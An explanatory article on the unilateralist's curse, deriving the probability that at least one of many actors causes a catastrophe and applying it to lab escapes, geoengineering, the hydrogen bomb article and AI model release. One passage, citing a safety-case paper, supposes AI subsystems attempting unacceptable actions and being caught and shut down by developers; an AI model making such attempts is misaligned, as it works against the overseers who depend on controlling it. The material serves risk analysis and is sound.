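# The unilateralist's curse and how the chance of catastrophe grows with the number of capable actors

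## The chance that at least one of many actors causes a disaster

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for harmful initiatives to go ahead too often when several well-meaning actors can each act alone, based on their own estimates of whether the initiative is a good idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) set out its mathematics in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse is one case of a more general effect. When any one of many people, companies or states can cause a harm that falls on everybody, the harm becomes more likely as the number of such actors grows, whatever their motives. A short formula gives the size of this effect.

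Research on dangerous viruses illustrates the effect well because there are accident records to work from. In 2013, 22 virologists announced their interest in making strains of H7N9 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) estimates the chance that at least one laboratory doing such work would let a virus out. American records from 2004 to 2010 show four undetected or unreported staff infections at registered high-security laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years of operation, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. The paper uses this rate as the chance of an escape. If ten laboratories did the work for ten years, the chance of at least one escape would be 18%.

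### Deriving the formula

A capable actor is a person, group, company or state able to carry out every step needed to cause a particular harm. N is the number of capable actors, and p is the probability that a given capable actor causes the harm within a stated period. The value of p depends on the length of that period. For example, a laboratory with a 0.2% chance of causing the harm each year has about a 2% chance of causing it over a decade.

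Adding up the actors' separate probabilities gives the wrong answer, because the sum counts twice any case in which two actors both cause the harm. It is easier to start from the chance that nobody does. A single actor does not cause the harm with probability 1 - p. If the actors are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that neither of two actors causes it is (1 - p)^2, and the chance that none of N actors does is (1 - p)^N. Either nobody causes the harm or at least one actor does, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and

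P(at least one) = 1 - (1 - p)^N.

If each of N actors independently has probability p of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 - (1 - p)^N. When p is above zero, 1 - p is below 1, so (1 - p)^N approaches zero as N grows. The chance of harm therefore approaches certainty, however small p is.

In the laboratory case there are 100 laboratory-years, and 1 - 0.998^100 is 0.18. (Years pile up in the same way as actors, so ten laboratories at 2% per decade give the same answer.)

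Most of the difficulty lies in estimating p. The US Department of Homeland Security once put the chance of an escape from a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas at over 70% across its 50-year life, or about 2.4% a year. With that figure, Klotz and Sylvester get 91% for the ten laboratories. The department later cut its estimate to 0.11% for the whole 50 years, which would lower the result to about 0.2%. A National Research Council committee sharply criticised the lower estimate for its optimistic assumptions about human error, and Klotz and Sylvester side with the committee. With N and the period unchanged, the formula gives 0.2%, 18% or 91%, depending on the estimate of p.

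The result also depends on which harm p refers to. In their worst case, Klotz and Sylvester multiply the 91% chance of at least one escape by a 30% chance that an escaped virus starts a pandemic, which gives 27%. But at 2.4% per laboratory per year, the expected number of escapes over the decade is more than two, and each would carry its own 30% risk. If the harm is a pandemic, then p is 2.4% × 30%, or 0.72% per laboratory per year, and the formula gives about 51%, nearly twice their figure.

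More recent estimates fall near the lower end of their range. Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, put the chance of a release from the 14 laboratories then doing this kind of research at 16% over five years. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, cite the same estimate as 15.8%, with an annual rate of 0.003 per laboratory. These two numbers are slightly inconsistent, because a rate of 0.003 would give 19%, while 15.8% corresponds to roughly 0.0025. Cohen and colleagues think the true risk is probably higher, because the estimate covers only one class of pathogen and the number of high-security laboratories has since grown.

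### How the chance grows with N

The table takes p = 0.001, a 1 in 1,000 chance per actor over whatever period is at issue.

| Capable actors (N) | N times p | Chance that at least one causes the harm | Added by one more actor (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.099 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.090 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63.2% | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 1,000% | above 99.99% | 0.0000045 |

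The second column, Np, is a shortcut that many people use without noticing. While Np is small, it is almost exactly right, and ten times as many actors means about ten times the risk. At N = 100 it is already slightly too high. At N = 1,000 it gives a probability of 1, although there is still more than one chance in three that nothing happens. This is because Np is the average number of actors who cause the harm. When that average is 1, outcomes in which two or more actors cause the harm are balanced by others in which nobody does.

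A better approximation is 1 - e^(-Np), where e is the constant 2.718... It works because the natural logarithm of 1 - p is very close to -p when p is small. Sotos (2018) proves this in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, a model of how long a civilisation lasts when many of its members can end it. For p = 0.001 the logarithm is -0.0010005, and even for p = 0.1 it is only -0.105. Since (1 - p)^N is e raised to the power N ln(1 - p), it is close to e^(-Np). This approximation needs p to be small but puts no limit on Np, and it reproduces every entry in the table's third column to the precision given. It expands to Np - (Np)^2/2 plus smaller terms, so the simple product Np overshoots by about half its own square. The overshoot is about half a percentage point at Np = 0.1, and by Np = 1 the product is useless as a probability.

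The chance of a disaster grows roughly in proportion to the number of capable actors only while that chance is small. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of how AI could cause mass harm, cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. It treats the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of such people, so if AI assistants increase that number by orders of magnitude, the risk rises by orders of magnitude too. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 30,000 has a one in a million chance of causing a pandemic in some period. The total chance is then about 3%. Ten times as many people raise it to 26%, and another tenfold increase raises it to only 95%, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

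### What one more actor adds

Going from N actors to N + 1 raises the chance of harm by

(1 - p)^N - (1 - p)^(N+1) = p(1 - p)^N.

A newcomer changes the outcome only if none of the N existing actors causes the harm, which has probability (1 - p)^N, and the newcomer does, which has probability p. Each newcomer is as dangerous as everyone else, but the chance that it changes the outcome shrinks as N grows. With p = 0.001, the thousandth actor adds less than half as much risk as the first, and the ten-thousandth adds practically none.

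If each actor has a probability p = 0.001 of causing harm, halving the number of actors from 1,000 to 500 lowers the chance that at least one causes harm from 63% to 39%, but halving it from 10,000 to 5,000 leaves that chance above 99%. The chance reaches 50% at 693 actors, and in general at about 0.7/p actors.

This reasoning assumes that the disaster can happen only once, or that a second one would hardly matter. That is clearly true of extinction, but two pandemics are worse than one, so for pandemics the expected number of disasters, Np, may be a better measure. Each new actor raises it by p, so the ten-thousandth actor adds as much expected damage as the first.

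### What the formula assumes

The calculation needs a definite N, and it is easy to count the wrong people. Sotos counts only those who can carry out every step, from making or obtaining a weapon to delivering it on a sufficient scale. By that standard, he estimates that about two actors could end civilisation with nuclear weapons, even though bomb designs are comparatively well known. Counting competitors can also mislead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models two versions of a race between AI developers. In the first, every developer carries an independent risk of causing a disaster, so each entrant lowers the chance of safety. In the second, only the winner can cause a disaster, so if all developers are equally careful, the overall risk is p regardless of how many enter.

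Using a single fixed p is another simplification. If actors have different probabilities, the chance that nobody causes the harm is the product of each actor's 1 - p, which is how the first version of the race model works. The average p can then understate the danger. If a thousand actors each have a p of 0.001, the chance of disaster is 63%. If 999 of them have no chance of causing a disaster and one is certain to cause it, the average is still 0.001, but the chance of disaster is 100%. The value of p can also change over time or with the number of actors.

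Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the actors are independent. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the claim that an AI system is safe, gives the at-least-one formula for a group of AI subsystems that might each do something unacceptable, but rejects it as naive. One reason is that developers may notice failed attempts and respond. Suppose they shut everything down as soon as they catch one clear attempt, and every attempt either succeeds or is caught. The first attempt then either causes a catastrophe or triggers the shutdown, so the overall risk cannot exceed the chance that a single attempt succeeds, however many subsystems there are.

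Finally, one actor must be able to cause the catastrophe alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the number of people one person could harm has grown over time, from perhaps five with a rock to 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945, and concludes that sufficiently powerful, widely available tools might let a single person devastate society. If a catastrophe takes several actors at once, or if one actor's success does only part of the damage, 1 - (1 - p)^N is the probability of something smaller than the catastrophe.

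### The formula and the curse

The claim that more capable actors mean a higher chance of disaster is often paired with the claim that good intentions do not prevent it. The at-least-one formula establishes only the first and does not address motives. Sotos defines p as a sum over every reason an actor might trigger the disaster, including hatred, mental illness, ineptitude and equipment that does not fail safely. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) gives an example based on accident alone: if 500 people each have a doomsday button and a 1% chance of pressing it by mistake in a decade, the chance of doom within the decade is 99%. Accidents are also the main problem in the laboratories, where Klotz attributes between 67% and 79% of reported incidents to human error, depending on the data set.

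The unilateralist's curse supports the second claim because it explains why p is above zero even when everyone means well and nobody has an accident. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty nations, each able to cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and sprays. If spraying is in fact a bad idea, then p is the chance that a nation's honest estimate is wrong enough to make spraying look worthwhile. The probability that at least one nation sprays is again 1 - (1 - p)^N.

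The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A government about to spray might stop if it considered that nineteen others had looked at the same question and declined. The same thought will not stop a terrorist or protect a technician whose glove has torn.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* discusses malicious actors, of whom only one need succeed, in the same paragraph as a research team that publishes an AI system with biological skills in the hope of saving lives, although most other teams think this too risky. These cases belong to two stages. The first is a unilateralist situation in which a fairly small number of research teams each decide whether to publish, and p is the chance of an honest misjudgement. In the second, after the system is published, N includes everyone it enables to build a weapon, and p is largely a matter of malice. Commey (2026), in *Who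 Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the release of open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters can be downloaded, so that the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw them) in a similar way. In that model, broad release affects opportunistic attackers mainly by changing how many people with few resources can act. One team's mistake in the first stage can therefore raise N in the second by a very large factor.

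## The unilateralist's curse: well-meaning actors who misjudge

The at-least-one formula takes p as given. For well-meaning actors, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) derives p from how harmful an initiative is and how badly people tend to misjudge it. The 2016 version keeps the model and its numbers and adds several real cases.

### How the model works

Suppose each of N actors could carry out an initiative alone, such as publishing a dangerous finding. The initiative's true value, V*, is positive if it would do more good than harm and negative if the reverse. Every actor wants it to happen only if V* is positive, but nobody knows V*. Each actor's estimate is V* + d, where d is a random error independent of the other actors' errors. F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x.

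The actors are naive, which here means that each goes ahead whenever its own estimate is positive, without asking what the others' restraint implies. If the initiative is harmful, an actor wrongly goes ahead when V* + d is above zero, or in other words when d is above -V*. The probability of this is

p = 1 - F(-V*).

Since 1 - p is F(-V*), the at-least-one formula becomes

P(a harmful initiative goes ahead) = 1 - F(-V*)^N.

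Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of errors lie between -1 and 1. They set V* at -1, which makes the harm about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so each actor has a 15.9% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is 49.9%. (Bostrom and colleagues say it exceeds 50%, which is very slightly too high.) With ten actors it is 82%, and with twenty it is 97%.

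The table gives the chance that an initiative goes ahead for other values of V*, with the same distribution of errors.

| True value V* | 1 actor | 4 actors | 10 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| -2 | 2.3% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 36.9% |
| -1 | 15.9% | 49.9% | 82.2% | 96.8% |
| -0.5 | 30.9% | 77.1% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| -0.1 | 46.0% | 91.5% | 99.8% | above 99.9% |
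| +0.5 | 69.1% | 99.1% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| +1 | 84.1% | 99.9% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

The chance of a mistake depends on the size of the harm relative to the errors. If the actors halved their errors, an initiative worth -1 would lie two standard deviations below zero, and the row for -2 would apply. With twenty actors, the chance of a mistake would fall from 97% to 37%.

As N grows, the chance of a mistake approaches certainty, with one exception that Bostrom and colleagues describe in a note to the working paper. If errors have an upper limit and the initiative's harm exceeds that limit, F(-V*) equals 1 and no number of actors will produce a mistake. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so a large enough group will include somebody who sincerely favours even a catastrophic plan. At V* = -5, however, the chance of a mistake reaches 50% only with about 2.4 million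 actors. Such figures call for caution because they depend on how often sincere people make enormous errors, which a normal distribution may describe badly.

### Why good initiatives suffer less than bad ones

Although overestimates and underestimates are equally likely in this example, one overestimate can be enough to launch a bad initiative, while a good initiative fails only if every actor underestimates it badly enough to refrain. At V* = +1, each actor again has a 15.9% chance of being wrong, but the chance that four actors are all wrong is 0.06%.

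Of the bad initiatives, mildly bad ones are the most likely to go ahead. When V* is just below zero, each actor is almost as likely to favour the initiative as to oppose it. With ten actors, this is like tossing a nearly fair coin ten times, where a single head is enough for the initiative to go ahead. Each of these mistakes does little damage, however. The expected loss is the harm multiplied by the chance that it happens. With five actors, it peaks at 0.58, when V* is about -1. Much worse initiatives would do more damage, but they seldom have even one supporter. With twenty actors, the expected loss peaks at 1.14, when V* is about -1.4, so a larger group makes worse mistakes and makes them more often.

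Extra actors also do some good, because they go ahead with worthwhile initiatives that one overcautious actor would have dropped. Suppose V* varies from one initiative to the next, following the same bell curve as the errors, so good and bad initiatives are equally common. A single naive actor then gains 0.28 per initiative on average, compared with 0.40 for somebody who always knew V*. Two naive actors also gain 0.28, because the added benefits exactly offset the added mistakes. With more than two actors, the added mistakes outweigh the added benefits, and the average gain falls to 0.26 with three actors and 0.23 with four. It approaches zero as N grows, because nearly every initiative then goes ahead, good or bad.

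The curse is most severe when nobody can reverse the action. Bostrom and colleagues think a milder form persists when somebody can, because undoing the action takes resources, the damage may occur before anyone notices, and actors who disagree may get into a wasteful contest of doing and undoing it.

### Why good intentions and unbiased estimates are not enough

The derivation assumes that all N actors want the same thing and disagree only about whether the initiative would achieve it. Selfish actors can also cause harm, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, because an initiative may benefit one actor while hurting everybody else. More accurate estimates would prevent mistakes among well-meaning actors, but not this kind of harm.

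The curse also occurs without biased estimates, since the errors in the example average zero. Optimism makes matters worse, but it is a separate problem because it would do so even with one actor. If people overestimate the value of initiatives by 0.5 on average, a lone actor considering an initiative worth -1 goes ahead 31% of the time instead of 16%.

Pessimism makes actors less likely to launch an initiative and could sometimes cancel the curse, although Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this is rare. If twenty actors each underestimated initiatives by 1 on average, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one of them would launch an initiative worth -1. As long as large enough errors remain possible, a fixed amount of pessimism cannot offset an ever-growing number of actors.

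### The highest estimate decides

The curse closely resembles the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. Even if the bidders' average estimate is accurate, the winner will probably pay too much. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everybody else at the auction thought the item was not worth the final price.

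More bidders make overpayment more likely, for the same reason that more actors make a harmful initiative more likely. With the bell curve used above, the highest of four estimates exceeds the true value by 1.03 on average, the highest of ten by 1.54, and the highest of twenty by 1.87. The main difference between the two curses is that a bidder hopes for a private gain and bears the loss personally, while the actors in the model are trying to help everyone, and everyone suffers if one of them gets it wrong.

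Under the unilateralist's curse, adding well-meaning and fairly competent people makes a group's decisions worse, which appears to contradict Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Under the theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Bostrom and colleagues express the theorem in terms of averages. As the group grows, the average estimate tends to move towards the truth, while the highest estimate tends to move further above it.

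Both results can hold for the same people with the same opinions, because they concern different ways of deciding. If five actors consider an initiative worth -1, a majority would wrongly approve it 3% of the time, but at least one would go ahead 58% of the time. With 21 actors, the majority would be wrong about once in 8,500 cases, while the chance that somebody goes ahead rises to 97%. The group has more than enough information to avoid the mistake, but nearly all of it goes unused when each member acts on their own estimate alone. Remedies for the curse are meant to use more of that information or to take the decision away from the most optimistic member.

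### When any one member can block

In a unilateralist situation, each member of a group can undertake or block an initiative whatever the others want. If everyone must agree before a good initiative can go ahead, the outcome depends on the lowest estimate of its value, so one member who underestimates it can stop it. A member blocks a good initiative with probability F(-V*), so the chance that at least one of N members does so is 1 - (1 - F(-V*))^N. Because blocking mirrors the original case, the probabilities for V* = +1 and normal errors are the same as before: 15.9% for one member, 58% for five and 97% for twenty.

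Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, and Baldr stays in the underworld. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft condemning Israeli settlements, saying it would impede peace talks. The veto fits the model if that was the real reason and it was mistaken. But Bostrom and colleagues accept that some vetoes serve national interests, and an outsider cannot easily tell which ones.

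*Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) models somebody who needs several people to accept a project, and finds that the task amounts to persuading the least willing of them. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) compares firms in which any member can block a decision with firms in which any member can approve one, and shows that a firm with the same members can have very different attitudes to risk under the two rules. Neither rule is safer in every respect. If any of five well-meaning members can veto an initiative, one worth -1 has only a 0.01% chance of passing, but more than half of all initiatives worth +1 are also blocked.

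### Rabbits in Australia

Bostrom and colleagues' historical cases fit their definition less neatly than their hypothetical ones do. The model requires that the actors seek the common good, that the errors in their estimates are independent, and that the initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. For a case to be an example of harm from the curse, the initiative must also have been harmful.

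In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported about two dozen rabbits to his estate in Victoria, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants spread across the continent, and rabbits still cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year, according to Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*. Austin's motives, however, fit the model poorly. The National Museum of Australia explains that he released the rabbits so that he and his friends could hunt them. He may have believed that they would do no damage, but the benefit he had in mind was mostly private.

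Austin was also not unusually optimistic. The first rabbits reached mainland Australia in 1788, and the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* counts at least 90 more importations before 1859, none of which led to an invasion. Anyone judging by that record would have thought another shipment fairly safe. Cooke and Munday recount that the local newspaper praised Austin's new animals and warned only that his hares, which died within a fortnight, might become a pest. If most people thought rabbits were harmless, Austin shared their error and was not an optimist acting against a cautious majority.

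The harm also depended on which rabbits people released. Alves and colleagues compared genetic data from 187 rabbits and found that 57 of the 62 from mainland Australia belonged to one closely related group, which they traced to Austin's shipment. Earlier imports were mostly tame breeds, while Austin's included wild animals and their offspring, which probably coped better with Australian conditions. This conflicts with the assumption that an initiative has the same value whoever carries it out. The rabbits are a better example of the at-least-one formula, in which many people each take a small risk and one of them eventually causes a disaster, whatever their motives.

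### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Its editors believed that secrecy prevented the public from debating nuclear policy. The evidence that they meant well is strong, since even the other side accepted it. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979), the federal judge who blocked publication, called the magazine's campaign laudable and concluded that wise and patriotic people could hold opposite views on the matter. Morland (1999) later recalled in his essay *The Holocaust Bomb* that few critics had seriously questioned the defendants' motives.

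The governments that kept the secret fit the model less well. Bostrom and colleagues count four of them, while Warren mentions five countries with hydrogen bombs. Each government had military reasons to stay silent, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it thought best for the world.

The editors also knew the case against publication when they made their decision. Officials from the Department of Energy telephoned on 1 March, met them the next day, and explained why they believed that publication would help other countries build the bomb. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish anyway. This is still a unilateralist situation, because the definition allows actors to know one another's opinions. But it differs from the basic model, in which each actor follows only a private estimate.

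The outcome shows how hard it is to stop an initiative when several actors can carry it out. The court order held the magazine back for months, but newspapers printed letters that disclosed the secret or pointed to published sources for it. The government then dropped the case, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, and the article appeared that November. The newspapers did not act independently of the magazine, since the lawsuit had drawn attention to the secret.

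It also remains unclear whether publication did any harm. Warren thought it could help a medium-sized country develop the bomb faster. Morland replied, more than two decades after the case, that only the same five countries still had hydrogen bombs. He also reported that the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had first predicted that millions would suffer, came to think publication had helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Morland is not a neutral witness, and the number of countries with the bomb might have stayed the same either way. But if V* was positive, the editors were right to ignore the objections, and the case is not an example of harm caused by the curse.

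### Rotblat and the atomic bomb

A case that Bostrom and colleagues added in 2016 fits the model more closely. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might set off a chain reaction and a huge explosion. He correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments, and he chose to keep quiet. When war broke out, he decided that the danger of a German bomb outweighed the risks and told colleagues. By Bostrom and colleagues' account, this started Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Both mistakes would have made disclosure look better than it was. His motive was public-spirited, but here again it is disputable whether the disclosure did more harm than good.

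Physicists in several countries were working on chain reactions separately at the time, but they could still make the same mistakes. Warren cites an account in which a French team left an important effect out of its equation and no nuclear physicist anywhere noticed for about a year.

### Geoengineering by one of twenty nations

In a geoengineering case that Bostrom and colleagues invented to illustrate the curse, one nation sprays sulfate particles to cool the planet after nineteen others decline. With the bell curve used above, a split of nineteen to one would be typical of an initiative worth about -1.6. The chance that at least one of twenty nations would launch such an initiative is 64%.

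Real governments would probably put their own countries first. A hot country and a cold one could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to spray, because they would not gain or lose equally. The country that went ahead might have judged the effects correctly but cared less about the harm to others.

Armstrong notes that spraying would be cheap enough for most cities, let alone countries, so there could be far more than twenty capable actors. If they all decided independently, somebody would almost certainly start. But Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that a single city would defy the rest of the world, because governments usually handle such matters through long negotiations, sharing information and estimates. They might also rely on the same climate models and make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all twenty nations make the same error, so they all favour spraying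 or all oppose it. For V* = -1, the chance that a harmful project goes ahead then falls from 97% to 15.9%, the same as for one nation deciding alone.

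## How well-meaning actors can correct for the curse

Well-meaning actors can avoid most of the curse's mistakes without becoming better judges. Bostrom and colleagues propose that they follow a principle of conformity. Under this principle, an actor who could launch an initiative alone should become less willing to do so, to the point where, if everyone followed the principle, the group would be expected to launch the right number of initiatives. An actor who could block an initiative alone should likewise become less willing to block it.

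Actors can follow the principle by sharing what they know before forming a view, adjusting their own estimates to allow for the curse, or keeping their estimates and leaving the decision to a group procedure.

### Sharing information

If actors pool their estimates and act on the average, many of the errors cancel out. With five actors and the bell curve used above, the average has a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 1. The chance that an initiative worth -1 goes ahead then falls from 58% to 1.3%.

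A theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976 gives another reason to expect discussion to help. It shows that perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot disagree once they all know one another's conclusions and know that everyone knows them. Bostrom and colleagues put limited weight on this result because real people start from different beliefs and often still disagree after a thorough briefing.

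Sharing can also be impossible or dangerous. Actors may not know who the others are. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Consulting every other expert who might make the same discovery would itself cause much of the harm they want to avoid.

### Adjusting one's own estimate

An actor can allow for the curse without consulting anybody. Its decision to go ahead changes the outcome only if everybody else holds back, because otherwise somebody else would launch the initiative anyway. The actor should therefore ask what the initiative is worth if all the others have declined, which would mean their estimates were probably low.

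Careful bidders avoid the winner's curse in the same way, by bidding less than they think an item is worth. Economists call this bid shading. For a unilateralist situation, Bostrom and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

P(V* | decisive) = P(decisive | V*) × P(V*) / P(decisive).

Here P(V*) is what the actor believed about such initiatives before examining this one, and "decisive" means that the outcome depends on this actor because nobody else goes ahead. The actor should go ahead only if V* is above zero on average, given that the actor is decisive.

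Suppose there are two actors, and both V* and the errors follow the bell curve used above. An actor whose estimate is 0.4 should expect V* to be only 0.2, because half of the variation in estimates comes from error. If the other actor is naive and holds back, that actor's estimate must be negative. This lowers the expected value of V* to -0.17, so an initiative that looked mildly good is no longer worth launching.

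If all actors reason this way, each can set a threshold and go ahead only when its estimate of the action's value exceeds it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the threshold with the best joint result is 0.54 for two actors and about 1 for four, compared with zero for an actor deciding alone. When one of two actors has an estimate of exactly 0.54 and the other holds back, the favourable estimate and the other's restraint offset each other, so the expected value of V*, the action's true value, is zero.

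The right threshold also depends on how the others behave. If the one other actor is naive, the threshold rises from 0.54 to 0.84. A naive actor who holds back must have a negative estimate, while an actor using a threshold of 0.54 might hold back with an estimate of 0.5. An actor who suspects the others are reckless therefore has reason to be more cautious, because a reckless actor's restraint is stronger evidence against the initiative.

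Beyond two actors, each additional naive actor lowers the average gain per initiative. If everyone instead uses the best threshold, the average gain rises as actors are added, from 0.28 with one to 0.31 with two and 0.33 with four.

To make these calculations, each actor must know how many others there are, how good such initiatives usually are, how large the errors in judging them tend to be, and that the others are using the same strategy. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage this, especially since the value of a real initiative is seldom a single number. But someone who seems to be the only person willing to act can still make a rough correction by asking what the others may have noticed.

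### Deferring to a group decision

Actors can also keep their own opinions while giving up the power to act on them. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought".

The simplest example in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" is a rule that only the tallest person able to launch the initiative may decide whether to do so. Height has nothing to do with good judgment, but the rule removes the curse because the decision no longer goes to whoever is most optimistic. The outcome still depends on one person's errors and biases, and hardly anyone would accept such a rule.

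Existing laws and customs are easier to accept. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons developers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse. The agreement had no legal force, but it may have reduced the chance that a single editor would decide whether such a paper was published. National laws work less well when the consequences are international. If each country follows its own law, the most permissive country determines the outcome for all of them, so governments face the same curse.

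When no suitable institution exists, the actors can create one. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The microbiologists decided by consensus, but a group could also use a majority vote, in which one very optimistic member has little influence because the result depends on the middle opinion.

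Actors who cannot communicate can imagine a vote and go ahead only if they think a majority would approve. The better they can predict one another's opinions, the more this helps. But people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, and an actor who assumed that everybody agreed would behave exactly like one who hadn't imagined a vote.

### How the remedies compare

Bostrom and colleagues compare six strategies for five actors by plotting the expected result at different values of V*. The table gives figures for the same strategies and assumptions. In the last column, V* again varies between initiatives, following the same bell curve as the errors.

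| Strategy for five actors | Chance that an initiative worth -1 goes ahead | Chance that an initiative worth +1 goes ahead | Average gain per initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | above 99.9% | 0.21 |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% | 0.28 |
| Each uses the best threshold, about 1.13 | 8% | 95% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 0.35 |
| All share their estimates and act on the average | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.36 |
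| Everyone knows the true value | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

A majority vote does almost as well as full sharing, even though each actor contributes only a yes or no. Bostrom and colleagues say that the tallest-decides rule comes close to the threshold method. This is roughly true for harmful initiatives, but the rule loses 16% of the initiatives worth +1, about three times as many as the threshold method does.

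All these figures assume that everybody complies. If ten of twenty actors give up acting alone and the other ten remain naive, an initiative worth -1 still has an 82% chance of going ahead.

### What rational actors would do

The curse in its full form affects only naive actors, and an argument about juries shows why. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if all the other jurors vote guilty, and their votes are evidence of guilt, so a juror with doubts may vote guilty anyway. The paper shows that unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

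In a unilateralist situation, the group refrains from an initiative only if every member holds back, just as a jury convicts only if every juror votes guilty.

To apply the argument, suppose that an initiative is equally likely to be good or bad, and that launching a bad one is as harmful as failing to launch a good one. Each of N actors receives a private signal, either favourable or unfavourable, which is correct with probability r, where r is greater than one half. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no actor could do better by changing only its own.

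Suppose that every actor launches the initiative whenever its own signal is favourable. Consider one actor with a favourable signal. This actor's choice matters only if the other N - 1 actors hold back, and they hold back only if their signals are all unfavourable. In the decisive case, there is therefore one favourable signal against N - 1 unfavourable ones. The odds that the initiative is good are

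r(1 - r)^(N-1) to (1 - r)r^(N-1),

which simplifies to ((1 - r)/r)^(N-2) to 1. With three or more actors, these odds are worse than even, so the actor would do better to hold back. Following one's own signal is therefore not an equilibrium. (With two actors, the signals cancel out and the odds are exactly even.) If there are 15 actors and their signals are 75% accurate, the odds that the initiative is good are about 1 in 1.6 million.

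It is not an equilibrium for everyone to always hold back, either. If nobody ever acts, an actor learns nothing from the others' restraint. An actor with a favourable signal should then conclude that the initiative has a 75% chance of being good, and go ahead.

If all actors use the same strategy, the solution is for each to act on a favourable signal only some of the time. Call this probability m. Actors will choose at random only if going ahead and holding back are equally good in the decisive case, which requires

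[r/(1 - r)] × [(1 - rm)/(1 - (1 - r)m)]^(N-1) = 1.

The first bracket is the evidence from the actor's own signal. The second is the evidence from one other actor's restraint, because an actor holds back with probability 1 - rm if the initiative is good and 1 - (1 - r)m if it is bad. For 15 actors with 75% accurate signals, m is about 15%. In a note to the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case in which a green light is right 75% of the time, and point out that actors should respond to it less often as the number of actors grows.

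The table shows the results for signals that are 75% accurate.

| Number of actors | Bad initiative goes ahead: naive actors | Bad initiative goes ahead: equilibrium | Bad initiative goes ahead: majority vote | Good initiative missed: equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 43.7% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| 15 | 98.7% | 42.6% | 1.7% | 17.7% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 42.3% | approaches 0% | approaches 19.2% |

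Among rational actors, the chance of a mistake levels off below 100% as N grows. Each additional actor makes all the others more reluctant, so when the initiative is bad, the average number of actors who go ahead settles at about 0.55. The chance of a mistake levels off at 56% when signals are 60% accurate and at 24% when they are 90% accurate.

The limit also depends on the stakes. If a bad launch would be so harmful that actors want to be 70% sure before going ahead, the chance of a mistake approaches 12%, but the group misses 69% of good initiatives. If they want to be more than 75% sure, nobody acts, because no single signal is convincing enough. The group may then miss an excellent initiative even if its members' combined signals would have been convincing.

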